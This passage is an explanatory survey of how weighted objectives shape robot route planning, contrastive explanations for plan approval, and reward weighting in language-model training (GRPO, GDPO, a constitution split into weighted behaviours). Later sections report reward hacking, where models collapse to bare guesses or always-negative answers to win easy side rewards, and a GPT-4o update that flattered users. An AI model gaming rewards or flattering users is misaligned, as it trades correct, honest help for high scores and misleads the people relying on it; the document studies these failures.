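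Routes A and B differ so much on each attribute that their scores are enough to tell them apart. Other plans have almost the same score on every attribute and still behave in opposite ways. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a version of the treasure-hunting submarine game in which the treasures lie on both sides of the starting point. Two neighbouring plans on the Pareto front collect treasure of similar value in a similar time, but one sends the submarine left and the other right. Neither score reflects the direction, which could decide whether the submarine survives if hostile waters lie to the left.

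Their method compares how plans score with how they behave. They record 50 runs of each policy, and a neural network condenses each run, as a sequence of situations and actions, into three numbers. Averaging these gives the policy a position in a "behaviour space", where policies that act alike should be close together. Two measures then check whether policies have the same neighbours in both spaces. Continuity falls when policies with similar scores behave differently, and trustworthiness falls when policies that behave alike have different scores. For N policies and the k nearest neighbours of each:

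continuity = 1 − 2 / (N × k × (2N − 3k − 1)) × sum of (behaviour rank − k)

The sum covers each pair of policies that are neighbours by score but not by behaviour. The behaviour rank is 1 for the policy that behaves most similarly, 2 for the next, and so on.

Suppose a hospital has two short routes, one through the west wing and one through the east, with almost equal scores, and two long routes, also one through each wing, with almost equal scores. If behaviour is measured by how far the robot goes west or east, the short routes are at −2 and 2 and the long ones at −3 and 3. With k = 1, each route's nearest neighbour by score is in the other wing, but its nearest neighbour by behaviour is in its own. The short routes rank each other second by behaviour and the long routes rank each other third, so subtracting k from each rank gives a sum of 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6. Continuity is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25,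 a clear sign that similar scores can come from different behaviour.

Mone and colleagues used k = 2 in their tests. Besides the two treasure games, they trained policies for a simulated running cheetah, which trades speed against effort, and for a one-legged hopper, which has jump height as a third objective.

| Task | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure on both sides | 0.51 | 0.47 |
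| Treasure along one smooth curve | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Cheetah, 80 policies | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopper, 160 policies | 0.945 | 0.951 |

The hopper's results look reassuring, but they are averages over 160 policies, so the researchers also plotted the distance between scores against the distance between behaviours for each pair of neighbours on the Pareto front. Several hopper pairs had similar scores but very different behaviour. In videos of one pair, one policy lunged forward with large, forceful movements while the other stayed upright and moved smoothly. In another pair, one policy made aggressive jumps and often lost its balance, while the other took small, careful steps. The distances between behaviours were much smaller on the cheetah's plot, and the pair that stood out there showed no readily visible difference.

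Designers can use such pairs in the test for missing attributes, in which the manager compares plans that tie on every listed attribute. Mone and colleagues stress that the method can't determine whether a difference matters. For example, a left turn and a right turn may be equally harmless.

The distances also depend on the neural network, which the researchers tuned by hand. In the smooth treasure game, neighbouring plans should all be equally far apart in behaviour, but the measured distances ranged from 0.2 to 0.55. With three or more objectives, the plans along the front have no natural order, and the researchers' rule for choosing which ones to compare sometimes jumps between distant plans. The researchers describe videos only of pairs that had already stood out in the plots, so it is unclear how often two plans that the method rates as similar would look different to a person watching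 them.

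## Explaining a plan's trade-offs before approval

Before approving the robot's plan, the hospital manager needs to know what the plan gains because of the weights and what it gives up in return. Route B has a length of 4, an expected collision cost of 2 and an intrusiveness of 0, but nobody can tell from these figures alone whether the manager would have preferred another route.

A contrastive explanation tells the manager why the planner chose this plan over a named alternative. Naming the alternative keeps the answer short. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of a software agent that picks up its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of her office. If the question is why the agent didn't borrow someone else's card, only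 two parts remain: it had a card, and it prefers using its own.

### One alternative for each attribute

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, generate such explanations for a robot that trades travel time against collisions and intrusiveness. (MDP stands for Markov decision process.) Once the planner has chosen a plan, the software takes each attribute in turn:

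1. It sets a target that improves on the chosen plan's value by some minimum amount.
2. It plans again among the plans that meet the target, keeping the original weights on the other attributes and almost no weight on this one.
3. If it finds a plan, it states the gain, the loss and the planner's reason for refusing the exchange. If no plan does better on this attribute, it reports that the value is already the best possible.

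At equal weights on the small map, the planner chooses route B. Only route A is shorter, and only route A has a lower collision cost, so the same alternative serves for both attributes. Intrusiveness is already 0. The software fills in a fixed template, which for this map would read roughly as follows:

> I could shorten the trip from 4 to 3.414 and lower the expected collision cost from 2 to 1 by taking route A instead, but this would take me through one private and one semi-private location. I decided against it because the shorter, safer trip is not worth the intrusion.

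The text lists the occupied locations because an intrusiveness score of 3 would mean little to a manager. Sukkerd and colleagues report times and collisions as numbers, but for attributes without a standard unit, they count how often the robot would be "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive".

The last sentence of the template is the one a manager can disagree with. If a shorter and safer trip is worth entering two occupied locations, the weights are wrong. The template doesn't show how close the decision was, but designers could add the safety margin, which here is about 8% of the total weight.

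The method can also find plans that no weights would select. Suppose that in the second building the planner has chosen X, the fast and dangerous route. When the software looks for a safer plan, it still counts the weight on speed, so it finds the compromise, Z, before the slow and safe Y, and shows Z to the manager. This works because Sukkerd and colleagues exclude plans that involve random choices, on the grounds that the robot makes each trip once and random plans are harder to describe. If random plans were allowed, some mixture of X and Y would beat Z. A manager who wants Z will need a rule other than the weighted sum to select it.

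### A test with assigned preferences

To test whether such explanations help, Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people online and kept the 99 who passed checks on their understanding of the task. Each person received a price list to use as their own preferences, with entries such as $1 for every second of travel time. They then saw a robot's proposed route on each of three building maps, with its time, expected collisions and intrusiveness, and judged whether it was the best available route at those prices. The 16 price lists, with three maps each, made 48 different questions. The robot had planned with the participant's prices in half of them and with different priorities drawn at random in the other half. Fifty people also saw explanations with one to three alternatives, and 49 did not.

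The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.03 to 7.12. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this doesn't make people 3.8 times more likely to be right, although the paper's discussion puts it that way. The fitted model gives the probabilities:

log odds of being right = 0.75 + 1.34 (with explanations) − 1.01 (if the robot's priorities differ from the person's)

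probability of being right = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

| Robot's priorities | Right without explanations | Right with explanations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the person's | 68% | 89% | 1.3 |
| Different | 44% | 75% | 1.7 |

These figures are for a typical participant and a typical question. When the robot had the wrong priorities, people without explanations did slightly worse than chance. Their confidence averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4 whether or not the priorities matched, so a hospital shouldn't treat a manager's confidence in a plan as evidence that the plan fits. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42. The researchers also combined accuracy and confidence into a score from −4 (a completely confident mistake) to 4 (a completely confident right answer). In the mismatched cases, explanations raised this score from −0.24 to 1.48.

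The price lists made the task easier than a real approval, because a hospital manager has no such list. Participants with an explanation could use the prices to compare totals for the robot's route and the alternative, while those without one first had to find alternatives on the map. The experiment gives good evidence that showing people alternatives and their trade-offs helps them if they already know how much each goal is worth to them relative to the others. It can't separate the effect of the alternatives from that of the sentences around them.

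### A dashboard for trying out weights

People who don't know how much of one goal they would give up for another may need to try several exchange rates before they recognise the right one. Wohlrab and colleagues designed OBJUST, a slider tool, to let them do this. It grew out of a master's thesis, *A quality-focused explainability approach for robot mission planning* (Nilsson, 2023).

Nilsson began by interviewing seven people, from a first-year design student to software professionals with more than six years' experience. Thinking aloud, they tried to work out by hand which route a robot would take on a very simple map with given weights. Unless a single attribute had all the weight, nobody could explain satisfactorily why the robot took its route. Some didn't understand the formula, and others understood it but made arithmetic mistakes. They had only 45 seconds per task, and four of the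 seven complained about the limit. The result is good evidence that people can't quickly see the consequences of mixed weights, but not that they couldn't work them out with more time.

The interviews led to six requirements. People should be able to set priorities, see the best route with its costs, compare it with other routes, read why it ranked first, see where routes split or meet, and trace each plan back to the priorities that produced it.

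On the finished dashboard, the user compares attributes in pairs with sliders, and the software converts the answers into weights. A map shows the chosen route and, in other colours, the best route for each attribute alone. Pointing at a segment shows its cost and the routes that use it. A table lists the costs of every route, with the lowest in bold, and a short text gives the reason for the choice. In one of Nilsson's examples, travel time has a weight of 0.8 and collisions 0.2, but the robot doesn't take the fastest route. According to the text, the routes differed more on the other attributes than on time, as they did with the hospital manager's 80/20 weights.

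Seven people, four of whom had taken part in the earlier interviews, evaluated the tool. They worked on a map with 6 locations and then on one with 37, first by hand and then with the tool. All seven strongly agreed that it let them do their tasks and named the table of costs among their favourite features. Their explanations improved from task to task. People who knew little about route-finding algorithms found the text especially helpful. The list of important locations was less popular, and one participant found it annoying to read a name in the list and then look for it on the map.

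Wohlrab and colleagues call this "only a pilot study", and its design supports only modest conclusions. Nilsson recruited participants through existing contacts, and only one had worked with self-adaptive systems. Everyone used the tool after practising by hand, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants explained routes for weights the researcher gave them, so the study didn't test whether they could use the sliders to set weights that matched their own priorities, which is the tool's purpose.

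OBJUST also offers a narrower range of alternatives than the method of Sukkerd and colleagues. It draws only the chosen route and the best route for each single attribute, so in the second building it would show X and Y but never Z. Its text compares the chosen route only with the best route for the highest-weighted attribute. Nilsson wanted to let users choose which two routes to compare but ran out of development time.

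### Splitting a score into its parts

Systems that learn their behaviour often store only one number for each action, the total reward they expect to follow from it. Reward decomposition keeps a separate total for each attribute:

value of an action = expected reward from time + expected reward from collisions + expected reward from intrusiveness

The software still chooses the action with the highest sum, but people can now see what went into it. At location 1 on the small map, with equal weights, the robot has two possible first moves. Written as penalties, their values are:

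| First move | Time | Collisions | Intrusiveness | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To location 2 (route A) | 0.285 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.785 |
| To location 4 (route B) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.667 |

Keeping the parts of a reward separate needn't make a system perform worse. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compared two agents in a simulated highway task, only one of which had a separate output for each kind of reward, and found that their average rewards were in the same range. If the parts have already been merged into one reward function, a language model can read the code and split it into named components, as in *TalkToAgent* (2025). Someone should check that the names fit, because the components can add up correctly even when one has a misleading label.

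Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested the idea on 124 people without training in AI. The participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, where it earned points for damaging enemies and lost them for damaging friends. Some saw bars showing six kinds of expected reward, some saw maps of the parts of the scene that most affected the agent's estimates, some saw both, and some saw neither. Afterwards they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who had seen both scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither, but people who had seen only the bars did not. Success at predicting the agent's next move varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over time.

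The bars did expose a fault that the agent's behaviour didn't show. The agent appeared never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option, yet even when attacking an enemy, it predicted heavy penalties for attacking friendly units. It had learned while making random exploratory moves, so its estimates included penalties for its own future mistakes. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the bars. If the hospital robot's bars showed a large collision penalty for an empty corridor, the manager would have reason to question the robot's estimates before changing the weights.

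Each bar chart explains one action, so a route with forty moves would need forty charts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that such explanations may help laypeople see how objectives influence a decision, but that people need more before they can act on them. Someone approving a whole route will usually find it more useful to compare it with another whole route.

### How people explain a worse plan

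Comparing a plan with an alternative shows which is worse on each measure, but not why. If the manager asks why the robot can't avoid both the patients and the obstacles, the answer "route A is more intrusive" doesn't help much. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, studied the kinds of reasons people give. They described four planning tasks to 20 participants and showed them the best plan for each. They then added restrictions that made the plan slower or the task impossible, and asked the participants why.

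In one task, a driver has to deliver meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. With a refrigerated truck, the driver can stop at the grocer on the way. The meat spoils after 21 minutes in an unrefrigerated truck, so the driver has to go straight to the butcher, which takes longer overall. Of the 160 explanations the researchers collected, 123 gave a cause, such as the spoiling meat. The other 37 only described the difference, for example by saying the truck took a longer route.

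The researchers checked each stated reason by removing it from the task and planning again. If the meat never spoiled, both trucks would take equally long, so spoilage accounts for the whole delay. Their measure is:

convergence = 1 − (gap between the plans after removing the reason) / (original gap)

Of the 265 reasons they extracted, 159 closed the gap completely, 58 closed part of it and 48 had no effect. In a task about a satellite, several people blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, but the satellite could do this during another operation.

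The same check works on the small map. At equal weights, route A's penalty is 0.118 higher than route B's. If location 3 were public and the scales stayed the same, the gap would shrink to 0.007, so location 3's semi-private status accounts for 94% of it. If location 2 were public instead, the planner would switch to A and the gap would disappear. The shares add up to more than 100% because either change alone removes all or nearly all of the gap. Unlike the weights, this result shows the manager which location labels to review, since a label given to a corridor years ago may be out of date.

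Krarup and colleagues recommend that software look for reasons that close the whole gap between the plans without changing the quality of the original plan. That seems sensible, but the study recorded how people explain plans and did not test which explanations help listeners understand them. The plans also differed in how long they took or whether they worked, so participants did not have to explain a trade-off between weighted objectives. About 18% of the participants' reasons were irrelevant, so software that imitates human explanations needs the replanning check to avoid repeating such mistakes.

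### When the robot reports what it hasn't learned

Explanations can also help before the weights are settled, by telling people which of their priorities the software can't infer. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that learn weights from demonstrations. Suppose someone repeatedly guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table, always keeping the cup upright but passing a laptop at varying distances. The software can't tell whether they don't care about the laptop or were concentrating on the cup. It looks for attributes that vary unusually widely between demonstrations, such as the distance from the laptop, then names them and asks for new demonstrations that address them.

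Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Each gave demonstrations after a general request, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after hearing which attribute the robot was uncertain about. The researchers then measured how well the learned weights performed under the true weights, normalised by the range of possible results. Performance rose by 0.021 on average when the request named the attribute. It fell by 0.018 after the general request and by 0.016 after people watched the robot's attempt. The advantage of naming the attribute was statistically significant.

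Most of that advantage came from how the software used the demonstrations. When the request had named the laptop, the software treated the new demonstrations as strong evidence about the laptop and weak evidence about everything else. Without this adjustment, performance fell by 0.017 in that condition too. When the researchers made the adjustment in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the laptop justified the adjustment because it was a reason to believe that people were attending to the laptop. After watching the robot's attempt, people often misidentified the problem.

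Even when the robot named the attribute it was uncertain about, participants interpreted the request differently. Told that the robot was uncertain about its distance to the laptop, some kept the arm as far away as possible, while others moved it closer to demonstrate a safe working distance. Naming the attribute didn't significantly reduce workload. Five people preferred it, five preferred to watch the robot's attempt, and two preferred the general request. The robot always named the right attribute in this study, which a deployed system might not do. Merker and colleagues suggest accompanying the name with a picture of the intended behaviour. For the hospital robot, that could mean asking about private rooms while showing one route that enters them and one that doesn't.

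### Persuasion without understanding

An explanation can make people more willing to approve a plan without making them better judges of it. Winikoff found some evidence that contrastive answers increased trust, perceived understanding and confidence that the system was correct. But giving explanations had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervising a collision-avoidance system for ships spoke well of contrastive explanations, and one reported that seeing the alternatives made it easier to accept a proposed manoeuvre. That is a good result only if the manoeuvre was right, which a satisfaction rating can't establish.

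The experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues is the best answer to the worry that explanations merely persuade people to accept whatever a robot proposes. Half of its questions involved a robot with the wrong priorities, and persuasion alone would have made people's judgements in those cases worse. Instead, the explanations improved them by 31 percentage points. A quarter of the judgements were still wrong, though, and the people making them were on average more confident than those who had no explanations.

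Other recent studies also measure more than approval. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) paid its 131 participants a bonus based on the utility of the plans they reached with the help of explanations. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) shows people travel plans that depart from the traveller's original requirements in exchange for something else. In some of these plans, the decoys, the traveller's profile lists that something as unimportant. A hospital could likewise include a few routes planned with deliberately wrong weights in a demonstration. If the manager approves those too, the explanations aren't working.

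### Alternatives left out

The choice of alternative strongly influences the verdict, and the software usually makes that choice. Suppose the small map again includes the intermediate route D, 3.7 units long, and that collisions don't count. With weights of 80/20 for time and intrusiveness, the planner picks route B. The manager's real priorities are 85/15. Under those weights, D scores highest at 0.164, followed by B at 0.15 and A at 0.125.

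If the software looks for a route at least 0.1 units shorter than B, it finds D, and the manager can see that the plan should change. If it requires a route at least 0.4 units shorter, only A qualifies. The manager then compares B with A, correctly prefers B, and approves the wrong route, even though every sentence in the explanation is true. Sukkerd and colleagues warn against setting the minimum too low, since the alternative may then be almost identical to the chosen plan, and suggest treating it as a target that the software may miss at a penalty. They do not say how large the minimum should be.

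The person approving a plan can choose the alternative plan instead. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a web tool in which users select a question about a plan, such as why it includes a certain action. The software changes the problem to fit what the user expected, plans again and contrasts the new plan with the original. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, by Brandão, Canal and colleagues, users specify the movement they expected from a robot. If that movement is impossible, the software finds the nearest possible one and asks whether they meant that.

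A user's suggestion can also reveal that the planner missed something. In one example from Brandão and colleagues, the planner had 10 seconds to find a way for a robot to reach a shelf, and would have found the user's path if given 30. It would have been false to tell the user that their path was "not worth it". The 29 roboticists who reviewed these explanations gave them a median satisfaction of 6 out of 7, against 4 for the planners they normally used, but the study didn't test how well they understood the explanations. One roboticist asked whether users should see a single explanation or all the possible ones.

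For the hospital, it makes sense to compare the plan with a few alternatives, some from the software and some from the manager. A manager who believes that the second building has only a fast route and a safe one won't think to ask about Z, so the software has to propose some alternatives. It can search with both a small and a large minimum improvement, which on the small map would find D as well as A. Designers can also add a typical plan from each group they found when they mapped the weights. The manager should then be able to draw their own route and see its trade-offs.

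## Weights that train a language model

A planner reads its weights every time it plans, so the hospital manager can change a number and see a new route almost at once. Developers of language models also weight several aims, such as correct answers, short answers and a pleasant tone, but they use those weights only during training. The model writes answers, software scores them using the weights, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the developers later change a weight, the model's behaviour stays the same until they train it again.

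The weights also act less directly than they do in a planner, which searches all the available plans. Training compares only the answers the model writes, so a weight can affect the model only through differences between those answers.

### How a weight can cancel out

A widely used training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, for example 4 or 16.
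2. Software scores each answer on every reward, multiplies the scores by the weights and adds them up.
3. It converts each total into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group.
4. The training program makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

advantage = (answer's total − group average) / standard deviation of the group's totals

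Subtracting the average removes any reward that all the answers earn equally. If every answer is equally polite, politeness adds the same amount to each total and to the average, so it has no effect whether its weight is 0.1 or 10.

The division also removes the size of a difference. Suppose the hospital trains a language model to propose the robot's route on the small map, and the model writes two proposals, one for route A and one for route B. At equal weights, B's total is 0.118 higher. With all the weight on intrusiveness, it is one point higher. In both cases the advantages are −0.7071 for A and 0.7071 for B, so the manager's change of weights does not affect this update. If both proposals are for route A, both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about B, whatever the weights.

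*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, their advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. The advantages are the same if the second answer earns both.

Larger groups keep more information, because three or more totals can differ in their spacing. But *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that the advantage depends most on the rewards that vary most within the group. In one task that Liu and colleagues used, the correctness score ran from −3 to 3 and the format score from 0 to 1, so at equal weights correctness could vary six times as much. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, changes its training method for this reason.

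Some rewards lose part of their weight because they depend on the other answers in the group, as a bonus for originality might. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates that a bonus based on pairs of answers keeps none of its weight in groups of two, a third in groups of four and three-sevenths in groups of eight. Developers who use groups of four can compensate by tripling the weight if the bonus is symmetric, but no increase can compensate in groups of two.

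### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues, at the chip company NVIDIA, propose normalising each reward within the group before adding them up. Their method, GDPO, then rescales the sums across the whole training batch:

advantage before rescaling = (weight 1 × normalised reward 1) + (weight 2 × normalised reward 2)

When an answer that earns both rewards is compared with a complete failure, the advantages are now ±1.4142, twice the ±0.7071 for an answer that earns only one.

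For the two route proposals, GDPO reverses the direction of training. A win on any attribute now counts the same before weighting, and A wins on time and collisions while B wins only on intrusiveness. At equal weights A's advantage is 0.236 and B's is −0.236, so the model learns to propose A. The planner made the same switch when the designers scored the worst route 0 and the best 1. GDPO shares that scale's weakness, because the range depends on which answers are in the group. When only one of 16 answers is too long, its disadvantage is about four times as large as when half of them are.

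In tests, GDPO usually did somewhat better than GRPO. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to call software tools and averaged the results of five runs. Accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The format was correct in 80.7% of cases with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When the only change to GRPO was to leave out the division by the standard deviation, the format was correct in 0% of cases.

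They also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes. On problems from AIME, a hard school competition, the results were:

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
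| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Both methods made the answers much shorter but somewhat less accurate. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, as a developer naturally would to recover accuracy, hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit. The effect became clear only at 0.25. Meeting the length limit is much easier than solving the mathematics problems, and at full weight the model learned to do it within about 100 steps. Changing the condition for the length reward had more effect than changing its weight. Once the model earned that reward only for correct answers, lowering the weight also worked as expected, making answers over the limit steadily more common.

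### When the easy reward takes over

An easy reward can also destroy the behaviour developers care about most. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on mathematics with a main reward for correct answers and one of two side rewards. One side reward was for answers under 200 tokens, and the other was for negative final answers. The second was deliberately faulty, because the right answer was negative in only about 5% of problems. The table gives the share of problems each model solved at least once in four attempts.

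| Reward | 1.7B model, short | 1.7B model, negative | 4B model, short | 4B model, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48% | 48% | 63% | 63% |
| Equal weights | 14% | 3% | 22% | 4% |
| 0.9 for correctness, 0.1 for the side reward | 20% | 4% | 21% | 62% |
| Equal weights, each reward normalised separately | 15% | 3% | 22% | 2% |
| Side reward only if correct | 45% | 49% | 58% | 63% |

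When the rewards included one for short answers and all had equal weight, the models wrote answers of about nine tokens, enough for only a bare guess. Giving correctness nine times the weight prevented this collapse in only one of the four cases. On the smaller model, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 on negative answers eventually made nearly all answers negative, and lower weights only delayed this.

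Suppose a model solves a certain problem one time in twenty, and its reward puts a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity. A long, serious attempt scores 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 on average, while a short wrong guess scores 0.1. With these weights, guessing scores higher on any problem that the model solves less than about 11% of the time. The brevity weight at which guessing starts to score higher therefore depends on how often the model solves the problem.

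Group normalisation makes this worse. On that problem, about two-thirds of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. The answers in those groups differ only in their side reward, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that difference up to full size, so a weight of 0.001 would have the same effect as 0.1. A weighted version of GDPO would keep the side reward small in these groups, but Li and colleagues tested separate normalisation only at equal weights.

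Their remedy is a gate:

reward = correctness × (1 + side reward) / 2

Both scores are 0 or 1, so a wrong answer gets 0, a correct one gets ½, and a correct one that also meets the side aim gets 1. With the gate, the 4B model's answers were 44% shorter than with training on correctness alone, and its accuracy was 5 percentage points lower. The gate requires one aim to come first, which suits mathematics better than a dispute between a nurse and an operations manager. The tests were also severe, because a limit of 200 tokens leaves little room for reasoning. The 4,000-token limit in the NVIDIA study caused no such collapse.

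### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that the user ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

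Developers can weaken a reward this way without changing its weight. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and they add user ratings at 0.5, the main reward's share of the total weight falls to two-thirds. When the main reward gives every sampled answer to a question the same score, only the ratings affect what the model learns from that question. OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights or report an experiment that removes one change at a time, so its explanation is plausible but untested.

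Several checks failed to stop the release. Automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that the training had just begun to reward, so they were unlikely to reveal the training's side effects. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

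On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics are good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to offer some users an early trial. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The new tests are probably a more dependable safeguard than the change in weighting, because they can detect sycophancy whichever reward causes it.

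A later case was harmless but better documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increasing use of goblin metaphors by the company's models to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same task. Training applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Some of the model's own answers had also become training data for later versions. OpenAI removed the reward, which would have been enough in a planner, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company also had to add an instruction to suppress the metaphors.

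### Weights that miss their target

*Multi-GRPO* (2025), which trains an image generator, raised the weight on a general measure of human preference from 1 to 4, 7 and 10. The score on that measure improved, as developers might hope, but the scores for colour and for text within the image fell.

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, got a much less orderly result. They trained two models to turn written descriptions of business procedures into diagrams. Automatic measures scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax, readability and fidelity to the description. The study covered 48 configurations, each tested on 105 descriptions. These are the scores for models that had first learned from example diagrams:

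| Weights (syntax, readability, fidelity) | Llama 3.1 8B scores | Qwen 2.5 14B scores |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.926, 0.934, 0.594 | 0.888, 0.923, 0.567 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.662, 0.884, 0.551 | 0.881, 0.930, 0.585 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.871, 0.813, 0.593 | 0.812, 0.946, 0.592 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.801, 0.822, 0.564 | 0.816, 0.962, 0.548 |

Tripling the weight on any quality relative to the others lowered that quality in Llama's diagrams. When syntax had the most weight, the model ended up producing similar diagrams that broke many of the rules. A higher weight on readability made Qwen's diagrams more readable but worsened their syntax, while a higher weight on fidelity made them more readable and less faithful. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the four diagrams in each group differed too little on the favoured quality to provide a useful signal. They also suggest that readability improves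 most easily because simpler diagrams score better.

The team recommends equal weights as the default, but chance may explain part of the pattern. It programmed the equal-weight reward twice, in mathematically identical forms. When Llama started without the example diagrams, one form gave a syntax score of 0.839 and the other 0.664, almost as low as the collapsed score in the table. The significance tests compare scores across the test descriptions, not across repeated training runs, so they can't show how often the same weights would lead to the same model. The study provides stronger evidence that weights are an unreliable way to steer a model than that equal weights are best.

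### Weights that change during training

If some rewards are easier to learn than others, the training program could adjust the weights as it runs. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of doing this. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

The first method keeps the weights that people chose but multiplies the whole reward by a factor that is larger when the latest version of the model extends the Pareto front. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of answers, so a factor shared by the whole group cancels out. The differences in the GRPO runs, such as an accuracy of 0.850 against 0.832 in one comparison, may therefore be due to chance.

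The second method does change the weights. For each objective, it calculates the small change to the model that would improve that objective fastest, and measures how well this agrees with the change that would improve all of them together:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(step size × agreement)

The table compares it with three fixed settings under GRPO. Each figure is an average over the Pareto-optimal versions of the model saved during training.

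| Weights (accuracy, conciseness, clarity) | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Adjusted during training | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

The three fixed settings expressed quite different priorities but produced nearly the same model. Adjusting the weights during training gave the shortest answers, even though the weight on conciseness fell from a third to about 0.2 and most of the difference went to accuracy. Lu and colleagues explain that the model quickly learns to be concise and then gains little from more weight on conciseness. On two other models, shorter answers reduced accuracy and the methods helped little.

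Weights adjusted like this reflect what the model can usefully learn next and no longer record anyone's priorities. The rule can also lower the weight of an objective that conflicts with the others, as privacy conflicts with time and collisions on the small map. Stakeholders who had negotiated those weights would have reason to object.

### A constitution in weighted parts

The best results for readable weights come from *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026), which used many more weights. The researchers started with the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published to describe how its Claude models should behave. They split it into 329 behaviours that another model could score separately, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used the 89 that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust.

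Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, scored sample answers on these behaviours and ranked the answers according to the constitution. The researchers fitted weights that predicted the rankings, then changed selected weights by hand. They used the changed weights to pick the highest-scoring answer to each question from a fixed set, and trained the model to imitate those answers.

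The changes mostly had the intended effects. Shifting weight from liberal to conservative arguments made all three models' answers more conservative, including on political topics left out of the training. More weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful. The political weights had little effect on harmfulness, though a higher weight on helpfulness made some answers more liberal, especially Gemma's.

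The researchers also found a fault in the fitted weights before training began. Gemma's weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward would have encouraged behaviour that the constitution discourages. The researchers replaced that weight with a penalty. They then asked the trained models to rate the same text for a user who liked it and for one who disliked it, and the two ratings were much closer together.

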